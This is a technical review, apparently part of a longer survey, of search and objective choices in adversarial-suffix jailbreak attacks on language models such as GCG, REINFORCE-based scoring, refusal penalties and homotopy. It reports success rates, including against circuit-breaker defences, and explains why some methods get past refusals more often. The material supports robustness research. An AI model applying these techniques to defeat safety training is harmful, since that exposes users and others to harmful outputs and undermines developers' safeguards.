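With k = 15, this takes about 8,800 candidate evaluations, compared with 64,000 for 500 greedy steps at a batch of 128. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST succeeded for 89% of requests within one minute on a single graphics card, compared with 46% for the best of three other methods. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded for only 9% within one minute and 12% within two. These figures come from a lenient test that counts an attack as successful if any of five answers contains no refusal phrase. But for 50 requests to Vicuna, human reviewers judged 96% of the attacks successful, close to the automatic figure of 98%.

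The comparison does not show that the beam was responsible. The main results do not include ordinary GCG, and BEAST differs from gradient-based attacks in how it proposes tokens, how many it scores and how it builds the suffix. When Sadasivan and colleagues raised k from 3 to 15, success on Vicuna rose from 66% in 10 seconds to 98% in 2.65 minutes. But a larger k both widens the beam and gives each entry more continuations, so the number of candidates per step also rose from 9 to 225.

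A fair comparison of beam search and greedy selection would score the same number of candidates per step for both. For example, a beam of 15 suffixes with 15 continuations each gives 225 candidates, and so does greedy selection with 225 continuations of a single suffix. If the beam did better, the gain would come from keeping several options open.

A beam may keep fewer options open than its width suggests. BEAST keeps the best k candidates wherever they come from, so all of them can be continuations of one earlier entry. It also never changes a token once it has placed it. If all the surviving entries share a poor opening, BEAST cannot repair it, whereas GCG can edit any position at any step.

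### Changing several tokens at once

Some edits help only in combination. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) uses the term "single-token myopia" for what happens when a search scores tokens one at a time and misses phrases whose tokens work better together. Its basic method scores every token separately from the same starting state, while one of its variants scores whole phrases. GCG is less prone to this problem because it recomputes the loss after every edit, but it can still miss a pair of edits when neither helps alone.

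Changing two tokens in one step addresses this form of short-sightedness without a tree. In the nine-string example, such a search could move straight from AA to CB. *PAL* (2024) includes an extension of GCG that replaces several tokens per step. The difficulty is that GCG's shortlist of 5,120 single-token edits becomes about 12.5 million two-token edits. A batch of 128 covers one in 40 of the single edits but only about one in 97,000 of the pairs. The gradient is little help in choosing among the pairs, because a first-order estimate adds the effects of the two edits and leaves out any interaction between them.

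### Smoothing the gradient with momentum

Momentum averages the gradient over several steps. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, add it to GCG in a method called MAC. At step t, MAC updates a running gradient g:

g ← μg + (1 − μ)g_t

Here g_t is the gradient at the current suffix, and μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. MAC uses g instead of g_t to shortlist replacement tokens, and the rest of the step is ordinary GCG. Because the selection rule is the same, any gain comes from better proposals, not lookahead.

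Momentum should help more when GCG optimizes one suffix for many requests than when it attacks a single request. With a single request, the gradient at the current suffix has no sampling noise, and momentum only mixes in gradients from suffixes that the search has already left. In MAC's version for universal suffixes, each update uses the gradient for one request, which is a noisy estimate of the gradient across all of them. Momentum reduces that noise by averaging gradients from different requests.

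Zhang and Wei's results fit this account. With single requests to Vicuna-7B, the average success rate rose only from 75.0% to 76.6% at the best setting of μ. With universal suffixes, it rose from 38.1% to 48.6%. But the universal results come from five runs with standard deviations of 8.7 and 15.0 points. If the runs are independent, the 10.5-point gain is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. On Mistral-7B, the gain for universal suffixes was about 3 points.

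Averaging also can't correct the error GCG makes when it uses a gradient to predict the effect of swapping a whole token. Wang and colleagues measured this error by trying every token in the vocabulary at four positions in each of 20 suffixes, then comparing the gradient's ranking of the substitutions with their ranking by actual loss. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list, agreement was between 0.50 and 0.52 on four models, compared with 0.50 for a random ranking. For image models, the same measure usually exceeds 0.90.

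Despite these scores, the gradient does help GCG. Wang and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that picks replacement tokens at random. After 1,000 steps on Llama-2-7B, it succeeded for 37.5% of requests, compared with 63.5% for ordinary GCG. GCG samples from its shortlist, so the gradient can help by making good tokens slightly more common there, even if it ranks the full vocabulary poorly.

### Annealing and restarts

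Annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that the search can leave a poor region, but does so less often as the search proceeds. T-GCG, the randomised variant from the previous section, lowers the temperature for its shortlist by 4% per step, while its temperature for choosing the next suffix falls only as the loss falls.

T-GCG changes which candidate the search takes. It does not introduce moves to a worse suffix, which published GCG can already make. Tan and colleagues used 200 steps and a batch of 100. The table gives their success rates on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

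| | No refusal phrase found | Judged harmful by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7 (5.1) | 39.9 (3.2) |
| T-GCG | 73.6 (4.8) | 37.8 (5.3) |
| T-GCG with more random suffix choice | 66.9 (3.6) | 31.8 (3.8) |

T-GCG produced more answers without refusal phrases, but not more answers that GPT-4o labeled harmful. Annealing adds variety, but it doesn't indicate which of the worse candidates is worth following. T-GCG also randomizes both the shortlist and the choice of suffix, so the experiment doesn't show which change produced the additional answers without refusal phrases.

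Restarting from a new random string adds variety on a larger scale. In the nine-string example, a search that accepts only improvements reaches CB, the suffix with the lowest loss, from seven of the nine strings. From the other two, AA and BA, it gets stuck at BA. A single restart therefore succeeds about 78% of the time, and two restarts both fail about 5% of the time. A related method waits until progress stalls, then changes some tokens at random and continues. This preserves most of the progress but may not move the search far enough to escape the dead end. *Claudini* (2026), an automated search for better attack algorithms, provides the ranking of such methods discussed under comparisons at equal compute.

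BOSS, which makes ten short runs and continues four of them, comes closest to a controlled test of restarts. In the results that *Breadth Beats Depth* reports with GJO as the underlying attack, making several runs helped only when BOSS used its new score, rather than average loss, to choose which ones to continue. GJO alone succeeded for 64.3% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. BOSS succeeded for 62.8% when it used average loss to choose which runs to continue and the new score to choose the final suffix. Success was 76.8% when it swapped the two measures, and 82.7% when it used the new score for both choices.

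The gain also varies with the source model. With Yi-1.5-9B-Chat as the source, BOSS raised success on that model from 70.5% to 81.0% with GCG but only from 71.5% to 72.5% with GJO. According to the caption, the standard deviations for these results are placeholders, so the spread between runs is unknown.

BOSS used the same number of updates as the ordinary attacks, so this is one of the few comparisons with greedy search at a fixed budget. The paper also reports that BOSS cut GCG's running time from 471 to 195 minutes, and attributes this to the staged search. But the batch size was also the same, so the staging alone can't explain the speedup.

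### Solving easier problems first

Functional homotopy keeps greedy selection but changes the problem. Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the target model to make it less likely to refuse, saving checkpoints along the way. They search for a suffix that works on a weakened checkpoint, use it as the starting point for a checkpoint closer to the original, and repeat until they reach the original model. Neighbouring checkpoints behave similarly, so a suffix that works on one should need only small changes to work on the next.

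In their main version, the search at each checkpoint replaces tokens at random and keeps the best substitution. They tested it on 200 requests, with up to 1,000 steps per request. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacements | 37.5 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary GCG | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Random replacements with homotopy | 99.5 | 76.5 |
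| GCG with homotopy | 99.0 | 77.5 |

Random replacements do as well as GCG when both use homotopy, so better gradient estimates can't explain the gain. Homotopy changes the starting point at each stage but not the rule for choosing a candidate. The new starting point puts the greedy search in a region where small edits lead to success. This overcomes the search's tendency to get stuck, one consequence of short-sightedness, without adding lookahead.

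The comparison of compute is less clear. Homotopy uses binary search to move through the checkpoints. When an attack on a checkpoint fails, the method discards the suffix, tries a weaker checkpoint and does not count the failed steps, so the 1,000-step limit understates the compute it uses. But a GCG step takes 85% longer than a step with random replacements, so 1,000 random steps take about as long as 540 GCG steps. After 500 steps, GCG had succeeded for 53.5% of requests to Llama-2 and 44.5% to Llama-3. Homotopy's success rates are much higher, but how much of that lead would remain at equal compute depends on the number of uncounted steps. Fine-tuning adds only about 20 minutes in total for all 200 requests, but it requires the attacker to be able to train the model, which GCG does not.

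Wang and colleagues also looked at requests on which GCG failed and homotopy succeeded. On the original model, homotopy's suffixes ended with a lower average loss than GCG's. For these requests, at least, there were lower-loss suffixes that an ordinary greedy run did not find. They chose these requests because GCG had failed on them, so the results don't show how often greedy search misses such suffixes.

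Homotopy succeeded more often when the model was weakened further at the start. In a test on 25 such requests per model, it succeeded on all of them from the most weakened checkpoint, but on only 13 for Llama-2 and 6 for Llama-3 from a checkpoint closer to the original.

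## The view that the loss measures the wrong thing

The search methods in the previous section mostly aim for a lower loss, which helps the attacker only if it brings more of the answers the attacker wants. In the nine-string example, lookahead found CB, which had the lowest loss, but only CC reached the goal. Several research groups think real attacks often fail because of this kind of mismatch between the loss and the goal. They think greedy selection can stay as it is if the search minimises something closer to the goal.

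The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that change the score and leave the rest of GCG mostly unchanged. In one, the success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 35% to 73% without lookahead.

### What the loss assumes about the answer

Developers train language models by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of an existing text from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. GCG's loss also takes the earlier target tokens as given. But when the model generates text, it has to produce those tokens itself, and a different first token can change everything that follows.

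Suppose the target string has ten tokens and the search must choose between two suffixes.

| | Suffix 1 | Suffix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first target token | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Probability of each later target token | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Mean loss | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Probability of the exact target string | 4.6% | 0.6% |

GCG keeps suffix 1 because its mean loss is (−log 0.05 − 9 log 0.99)/10 = 0.31. But with suffix 1, the model has a 95% chance of opening with a token other than the target's first, quite possibly the start of a refusal. The high probabilities of the other nine target tokens then don't matter. With suffix 2, the model starts as the attacker wants 60% of the time.

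The loss correctly reflects that suffix 1 makes the exact target string more likely, as the last row shows, but the attacker doesn't need that exact string. If the model matches the target for five tokens under suffix 2 and departs from it at the sixth, it may be complying in different words.

The usual way of testing a suffix widens the gap. Liao and Sun, like most of the researchers discussed below, use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. (This is separate from greedy selection, which is how the search picks a suffix.) Any token with a probability above one half is then certain to appear. Suffix 2 therefore produces the whole target string every time, while suffix 1 fails at the first token if any other token has a probability above 0.05. Raising a later token's probability from 0.60 to 0.99 lowers the loss but doesn't change the answer.

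The search would rank suffix 2 above suffix 1 if the loss gave the first token more weight. In this example, a little under twice the weight of the others is enough. Scoring fewer tokens would also work. If the loss covers only the first five, suffix 1 has a mean loss of 0.61 and suffix 2 still has 0.51.

### Evidence from suffixes that the loss ranked lower

Liao and Sun found the pattern of suffix 1 in real GCG runs in 2024. This pattern helps explain why testing every scored candidate raised their success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to 76.7%. On Vicuna-7B, which refuses less, the lowest-loss suffix already worked for 93% of requests, and testing every candidate raised this to 100%. The smaller gain fits the first-token explanation, since a model that seldom opens with a refusal will less often refuse despite a low loss.

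In *Don't Say No*, also from 2024, Zhou, Huang and colleagues plotted loss against success. Among suffixes from the last step, the most successful one did not have the lowest loss, whether they measured success with a check for refusal phrases or with the HarmBench classifier. They also sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps, and the most successful one overall did not have the lowest loss either.

These plots are weaker evidence than they look. A score must track success almost perfectly to pick the single best of 50 suffixes, and a useful score can easily fall short of that. The plots show that the loss is imperfect, but they don't measure how much relying on it reduces an attacker's success.

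Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the first-token problem, which they call token shift. To correct it, they give the target's first tokens the most weight and reduce the weight along a cosine curve towards the end. In the ten-token example, such a schedule would select suffix 2 if the weights fell steeply enough.

### Dropping requirements that the attacker does not need

GJO, which served as a baseline for TACS, rests on a broader criticism of the target string. Yang and colleagues divide the loss into three parts:

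L(target) = L_early + L_tail + L_pattern

L_pattern is the difference between the loss on the target string and the loss on the answer the model would give once the attack works. It penalises a suffix when the model complies in its own words. L_early covers the first few tokens of the model's own compliant answer, and L_tail covers the rest, where differences are often in layout, which doesn't matter to the attacker. For example, Llama 3 puts a numbered step in bold after a blank line, while Llama 2 uses plain type and a single line break.

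Yang and colleagues also measured how much the target string differs from what the model would naturally write. On harmless inputs, the loss on the first ten tokens of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers was between 0.04 and 0.24. GCG's loss on the target string stayed well above that range even after its suffixes had started to work, so the model was apparently complying in different words.

GJO removes L_pattern by stating the desired opening in the input, which prompts the model to begin that way. It removes L_tail by computing the loss on only the first two tokens. The table gives success rates in per cent for each change alone and for both together, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets.

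| | GCG | Shorter loss only | Stated opening only | Both (GJO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 as source | 31.5 (27.6) | 25.8 (19.6) | 51.0 (25.3) | 85.2 (0.3) |
| Average over seven other models | 18.4 | 14.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama-2 as source | 50.8 (14.7) | 20.7 (7.6) | 81.7 (1.2) | 77.8 (1.5) |
| Average over seven other models | 20.5 | 18.6 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

Under the first-token explanation, the shorter loss should help by itself. It did not, and on Llama-2 success fell by 30 points. This may be because a suffix can make a very short opening likely while leading the model away from the request, which is the reason Zou and colleagues gave for rejecting a one-token target. Once the input states the full opening, two tokens may be enough to tell whether the model will follow it. Even then, the shorter loss helped only on Llama-3.

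Xiao's evidence for lookahead comes from a comparison that gave ordinary GCG a loss over two target tokens, which is close to the variant that did worst here. The comparison may therefore understate how well GCG works with a full target string.

Most of GJO's gain comes from stating the opening, which changes the input as well as the objective. Telling the model how to begin could make it more compliant even if the search used the old loss. Running ordinary GCG with the instruction in the input is close to the "stated opening only" column, but the instruction also brings the model's natural answer and the target string closer together, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested replacing the target string under a fixed budget, and their result belongs with the comparisons at equal compute.

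GJO is stable on Llama-3 while GCG is unreliable, even though both methods select candidates greedily, so greedy selection alone doesn't explain GCG's unreliability on this model. A greedy search may more easily reach an opening that the model would naturally write. If so, a better objective also fixes some of the failures that look like short-sightedness.

### Scoring answers instead of an opening

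An attacker who cares about the whole answer could have the search score whole answers, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues do in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, a GCG suffix for Gemma 1.1 7B gave the target opening a probability above 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly, so solving the first-token problem would not have made this attack succeed.

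Their search maximises the expected score E[R(y)], where y is an answer that the model gives to the request and suffix, and R(y) is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this expectation is the probability of a harmful answer. The search cannot compute it exactly, because the model could give endlessly many answers. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992, allows an estimate from a few samples:

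∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log p(y | r, s)]

At each step the attack collects up to four answers:

- an answer that begins with the target string
- one that the model produces by random sampling
- the one that the model produces by greedy decoding
- the most likely harmful answer found so far

Each answer's weight is its score minus the average score of the others. If three answers score 1, 0 and 0, their weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The search then favours suffixes that make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. A small constant in the formula keeps the weights from all being zero when every answer has the same score.

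The rest of the step resembles ordinary GCG, except that the program scores each edit by how it changes the likelihood of the weighted answers. It leaves the randomly sampled answer out of the scoring because a single random sample is noisy. The scoring still uses teacher forcing, but largely on text that the model has written, so the earlier tokens in each answer are mostly ones the model would produce.

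Geisler and colleagues tested the objective on 200 HarmBench requests with two search methods. The second, projected gradient descent (PGD), adjusts continuous mixtures of tokens and rounds them to actual tokens. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| | GCG, target string | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, target string | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
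| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its processing when it starts to produce harmful content. GCG's success rate rose from 2% with the target string to 23% with REINFORCE. It reached 50% when the search started from harmful answers that earlier attacks had drawn from the undefended model, but this figure covers only the requests that had such an answer.

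An ablation on Llama 3 8B shows which answers improve the search. GCG with the target string alone had a 35% success rate. Adding a random answer and extending the target to a full answer made almost no difference. Adding the most likely harmful answer raised the rate to 56%, and then adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%. The judge assesses the greedy answer at the end, so the last 17 points came from including in the search the text that decides the result.

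Geisler and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for the dispute over greedy selection. On 50 requests, they separated how GCG proposes edits from how it chooses among them. The attack still worked well when they used the old gradient to propose edits and the new objective to choose among them. Random proposals with the new objective also beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. The batches therefore contained better candidates than the ones the target-string loss was choosing, as Xiao also argues. But in this experiment, a greedy rule found them once it used a different score.

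Every version in the comparison that used REINFORCE anywhere also used it to choose which suffix to return at the end. Earlier results by Liao and Sun show that this final choice can make a large difference by itself, so the experiment may overstate the benefit of better choices during the search. The REINFORCE version also always keeps a harmful greedy answer once it has one, a rule that ordinary GCG lacks.

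Another concern is that, for GCG, the same HarmBench classifier supplied the scores during the search and assessed the final answers. A search that optimises a classifier's score can find answers that exploit the classifier's mistakes. The PGD results are somewhat reassuring, because PGD used a different HarmBench classifier during the search and its success still rose on all five models. But both classifiers come from the same benchmark and may make the same mistakes.

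In one run that Geisler and colleagues followed closely, the loss on the target string fell at first, and the model's greedy answer became harmful at step 17. The loss then rose while the answers became more reliably harmful. Ordinary GCG would have selected for lower loss and might have discarded a suffix that already worked.

### Penalising refusals and empty compliance

An approach that takes less computation keeps the target string and adds a penalty for answers the attacker doesn't want. Refusals suit this approach because they tend to use a small set of phrases, while useful answers vary with the request. Zhou and colleagues minimise −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of a refusal phrase. This penalty falls to zero as q does and can't go lower. Reversing the sign of the usual loss would mean minimising log q, which has no lower limit as q approaches zero, so the search could keep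 lowering the total by making an already unlikely refusal even less likely.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, deal with two failures in turn. In the first stage, the model may refuse even after writing the target opening. In the second, it may write the opening and then give an answer with no harmful content. With t as the target string, u as a refusal, c as the continuation that the model currently writes and t′ as its current opening, the two losses are:

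L₁ = −log p(t | r, s) + α log p(u | r, s, t)

L₂ = −log p(t | r, s) + β log p(c | r, s, t′)

The weights α and β control the penalties. The attack collects refusals beforehand by sending the request with random suffixes, and penalises them one at a time. It switches to L₂ when the opening of the model's answer overlaps enough with the target string, and returns to L₁ if refusals reappear for several steps in a row. L₂ only pushes the model away from its current continuation, in the hope that another will be more useful, so it does not require an example of a good answer.

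The second stage addresses a failure that reweighting the target tokens cannot fix. But both penalties use the form that Zhou and colleagues warned about, which has no lower limit, so the result may depend on choosing α and β carefully.

The main results give little evidence of how well this works. TAO-Attack succeeded for 100% of requests to Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 98%, 54% and 92% for GCG. But an earlier method, I-GCG, also reached 100% on all three by using different target templates and changing several tokens at once, so the test was too easy to distinguish TAO-Attack from I-GCG. Xu and colleagues also changed how the search proposes tokens, favoring edits whose direction matches the gradient over those that merely have a large estimated effect. The improvement over GCG therefore combines the effects of the new loss and the better proposals.

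### Choosing among candidates with a judge

The search can also keep the target-string loss and let a judge make the final choice. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, GCD, that does this. GCD gets its token proposals from a diffusion language model, which fills in masked positions using the text on both sides. The attack writes a whole 80-token prompt instead of adding a suffix, and selects edits greedily by a score that combines the target-string loss with a penalty for unnatural text.

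GCD keeps searching after the model's answer first begins with the exact target string. Each time the opening matches, the model writes an answer of up to 512 tokens, and a small language model rates it from 1 to 5. The attack builds a pool of at least eight prompts, preferring those rated 4 or 5, and a second model picks one. Two other judges assess the result: the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, which grades how completely an answer meets the request. The search never queries these two, so it has less opportunity to exploit their errors than REINFORCE-GCG had.

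Obtaining the exact target opening was neither necessary nor sufficient for GCD to succeed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GCD obtained that opening for all 48 requests, but the HarmBench classifier counted only 41 of the answers as successes, even though GCD had rated and filtered its prompts before choosing one. In an ablation that removed one component, GCD obtained the exact opening for 20 requests and succeeded on 31, so at least 11 attacks succeeded without the exact opening.

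The component that Turbal and colleagues removed is a form of lookahead. While part of the prompt is still masked, the diffusion model drafts the missing tokens before the target model computes the loss, so the score reflects a possible finished prompt. Without the draft, the attack deleted the masks and scored the remaining fragments, and its success rate fell from 85% to 65%. This doesn't show that lookahead would help GCG, because GCG's suffix is complete at every step and never needs a draft.

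The choice of model for the last selection made only a small difference, but the first judge had already filtered the pool by then. Success ranged from 83% to 92% across five selectors (40 to 44 requests), and picking at random among the highest-rated prompts gave 85%. Turbal and colleagues did not test a selector that picks the prompt with the lowest loss, which would have shown how much the judges add.

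GCD's lead over GCG is not a fair measure of this benefit either. Every attack ran for at most an hour on compressed versions of the models, and GCG succeeded for none of the 48 requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the uncompressed model it succeeded for 25%, and other researchers report higher rates.

GCG's lowest loss in the same experiment averaged 0.288, but that average is not enough to tell whether an attack would succeed. If it is a mean per token and the target has ten tokens, every token could have a probability of 75%, and greedy decoding would produce the entire target. The mean would be the same if the first token had a probability of 5.6% and the other nine were nearly certain, but the attack would probably fail.

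### How informative the loss remains

The loss is still useful. Liao and Sun themselves found that a lower loss made success more likely. Judging by their totals for Llama-2-7B-Chat over all 30 requests, a candidate drawn at random from the search would have worked about 4% of the time, compared with 20% for the one with the lowest loss.

That comparison overstates how well loss predicts success, because the pool includes candidates from early in the search, when almost nothing works. A second comparison reduces this problem by using only suffixes that had the lowest loss at their step. Liao and Sun saved 257 such universal suffixes and tried them on 100 requests. On average, about 30 of them (12%) worked on a given request, while the suffix with the lowest loss overall worked on 39% of requests. Even among these low-loss suffixes, choosing by loss worked much better than choosing at random.

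*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar relation in an attack that searches over readable prompts. One language model writes 16 prompts per round, a second explains why some have a lower loss than others, and a third uses the explanation to revise the instructions for the next round. On average, successful attempts started and finished with a lower loss than failed ones.

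Part of that difference may come from the requests themselves. A request that the model is inclined to answer tends to have both a low loss and a high chance of success, even if the loss can't distinguish two prompts for the same request. Sabbaghi and colleagues ran a more convincing check on their method. When they reversed the order of the prompts, so that the second model explained why the worse ones were better, the attack succeeded less often. The order by loss therefore contained information that the attack could use.

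The same experiments show why a low absolute loss matters less. On a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the loss stayed high throughout, yet the attack succeeded for 44% of requests. The successful answers did not begin with the target string, and some began with a refusal before complying. Geisler and colleagues also saw such answers. A refusal in the first token makes failure more likely but does not guarantee it.

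When Sabbaghi and colleagues transferred their attack to other models, relying on the loss to choose one prompt lowered the success rate. They optimised prompts on Llama-2-7B and tried them on GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. A single prompt, chosen because it had worked on Llama-2 or had the lowest loss there, succeeded for 34% of requests. When they tried all the prompts from the search, about 240 per request, at least one worked for 94%. They checked the successes by hand, so mistakes by an automated judge are unlikely to explain the difference, but some of it comes from making 240 attempts instead of one.

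Loss can be a good guide on average and a poor one among close candidates because its value depends on how much the losses differ. Let ρ be the correlation between low loss and success across a wide range of suffixes. If a smaller group has losses that vary only u times as much, and the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation within the group is

ρ′ = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

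With ρ = 0.9 and u = 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.2. The loss would then separate hopeless suffixes from promising ones quite reliably but would help little in choosing among the promising ones. Greedy selection uses the loss for both purposes, however small the difference in loss between candidates. Generating and judging an answer for every candidate would take far more compute than calculating the loss, but an attack could do so for the few candidates with nearly equal losses.

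## The view that greedy selection is good enough

An attacker needs only one suffix that works, not the best one, and there may be many. Liao and Sun found thousands of working suffixes, on average, for each request they broke on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The attack could therefore succeed about as often even if greedy selection is short-sighted and the loss is imprecise. If so, most of the extra computation in a more elaborate search is wasted.

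Much of the support for this view comes from older attacks on text classifiers, models that assign a label such as "spam" or "positive review". The attacker changes a few words so that the classifier gives the wrong label. These problems are much smaller than suffix search, and for some of them a greedy search provably gets close to the best result.

### A guarantee for edits with diminishing returns

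*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) treats the attack as a choice of which words to change. Each word has a list of permitted replacements, and the attacker may change at most k words. Let F(S) be the largest increase in the wrong label's score that the attacker can get by changing only words in S. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, but greedy search has an approximation guarantee if F is monotone and submodular.

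F is monotone if adding a word to the set never lowers its value. That is always true here, because the attacker can leave the added word as it was. F is submodular if a word adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. For any sets S ⊆ T and any word x outside T,

F(S ∪ {x}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {x}) − F(T)

The guarantee follows in a few lines. Let O be the best set of k words and Sᵢ the greedy set after i picks, starting from the empty set, whose value is 0. Because F is monotone, F(O) is no larger than F(Sᵢ ∪ O). Now add the words of O to Sᵢ one at a time. Because F is submodular, each adds no more than it would if it were added to Sᵢ alone. The greedy pick adds at least as much as any single word, and O has only k words, so

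F(O) − F(Sᵢ) ≤ k [F(Sᵢ₊₁) − F(Sᵢ)]

Each pick therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left:

F(Sₖ) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] F(O)

This bound is 75% of the optimum for two picks, 67% for five and 64% for 20. As the number of picks grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, but never goes below that.

A greedy search can achieve 67% of the best possible gain and still fail to change the label. Suppose the score starts at 5, the label changes at 50, and the best five edits would raise the score to 70. A greedy search that only just meets the guarantee gains 67% of the 65 available points and reaches about 48.6, so the attack fails where the best five edits would have succeeded.

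### Which classifiers meet the conditions

Lei and colleagues prove that returns diminish in two simplified networks. The first is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of text and keeps each filter's strongest response. An edit helps only if it exceeds a filter's strongest response so far, so a second edit that triggers the same filter adds less. The proof requires windows that don't overlap, filters that never lower the target label's score, and replacements that never weaken a filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which processes the words in order. Its memory must be a single number, its weights must be positive, and its response must flatten as the input grows.

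The convolutional result also needs a condition that Lei and colleagues do not state. It holds if each word has one possible replacement, but it can fail if a word has two. Suppose that three filters add 5, 5 and 6 points when triggered, and that the attacker has these options:

| Edit | Filters triggered | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| First word to a | 1 and 2 | 10 |
| First word to b | 3 | 6 |
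| Second word to c | 1 | 5 |
| Third word to d | 2 | 5 |

Changing the first word alone gains up to 10 points. Changing the first and third words gains up to 11, from b and d, so the third word adds 1 point. Changing the first and second words also gains up to 11, and adding the third raises the best total to 16. The third word now adds 5 points, so its value has grown with the size of the set. A greedy search that keeps every word it places starts with a and gains nothing more, ending with 10 of the 16 points. That is 62.5%, below the 70% guarantee for three picks. Lei and colleagues allowed up to 15 replacements per word in their experiments.

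The classifiers they attacked also fell outside the theorems in other ways. Their recurrent classifier had 512 hidden units instead of one, and their convolutional classifier used dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random. On the convolutional classifier, a search that changed up to five words jointly in each round did better than one that changed a single word at a time. With 20% of the words open to change, success rose from 28.4% to 45.4% on news articles, from 24.9% to 45.3% on emails and from 45.0% to 55.9% on Yelp reviews. The joint search was also faster. Interactions between words could explain the higher success rates. Lei and colleagues suggest another reason, that dropout noise can hide the effect of changing one word but is less likely to hide the effect of changing five.

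### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to suffixes

In the classifier problem, the guarantee covers which words to change, and F(S) already assumes the best replacements for them. A suffix attacker can change every token, so the best set of positions is all of them. The hard part is choosing a token for each position, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The argument still fails if each choice of token and position counts as a separate item. The derivation assumes every pick stays in place, but GCG overwrites earlier picks. Over 500 steps on a 20-token suffix, it edits each position about 25 times on average. A new token can also undo the benefit of an earlier one elsewhere in the suffix, because the model processes the tokens together. And two tokens can help together when neither helps alone, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

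Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, show how quickly this last problem weakens the guarantee. They use the submodularity ratio γ, which compares the sum of the gains from adding items separately with the gain from adding them together, and takes the worst case. For a monotone function, γ is between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if the function is submodular. If nothing else is known about the function, k greedy picks reach at least

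1 − (1 − γ/k)^k

of the optimum. For five picks, this is 67% when γ is 1, 41% when γ is 0.5 and about 10% when γ is 0.1. When γ is 0 there is no guarantee at all.

In the nine-string example, starting from AA, changing the first token to C lowers the loss by 0.4 and changing the second to B lowers it by 0.5, but making both changes lowers it by 3.0. The ratio is therefore at most 0.9/3.0, or 0.3. Even if the other conditions held, two greedy picks would be guaranteed to achieve only 28% of the best possible reduction.

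An experimenter could estimate how strongly edits interact in a real suffix search. GCG already computes the loss for every edit in the batch, so testing a pair of those edits together takes one more evaluation. If the joint reduction in loss is usually close to the sum of the separate reductions, greedy selection sacrifices little by considering edits one at a time. A sample of pairs can't establish a guarantee, since γ depends on the worst case, but it would show whether strong interactions are common.

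Greedy selection can also work well without a guarantee. Bian and colleagues wrote their paper partly to explain why it works well on many functions that aren't submodular. Researchers have to test whether it is good enough for a particular attack.

### Comparisons on text classifiers

Researchers often introduce a new search algorithm together with a new set of permitted edits, so a higher success rate may come from looser rules instead of better search. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by giving every algorithm the same permitted edits. It used three sources of replacement words, each with fixed limits on changes to meaning and grammar, and let the algorithms change each word only once. The targets were BERT, an early transformer model, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

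The table gives results for BERT with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. Each entry is the success rate in per cent, followed by the average number of model queries per successful attack.

| | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in a fixed order | 54.3 (238) | 54.0 (40) | 46.7 (30) |
| Greedy, any word at each step | 63.2 (1,480) | 59.4 (69) | 49.6 (19) |
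| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3 (9,674) | 65.8 (303) | 52.6 (49) |
| Particle swarm | 74.9 (28,971) | 65.4 (2,078) | 51.9 (975) |

The fixed-order method ranks the words by how much deleting each one changes the score, then replaces them in that order. Particle swarm optimisation keeps 60 versions of the text and combines them with the best versions found so far.

Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and replacement source, a beam of eight beat greedy search by an average of 2.1 percentage points. The largest difference was 6.4 points. The beam needed between 1.6 and 6.8 times as many queries per success. Particle swarm's largest lead over greedy search in the table was 11.7 points, on Yelp reviews, but it needed about 20 times as many queries. Yelp reviews are much longer than the other texts, so greedy search can miss more combinations of edits.

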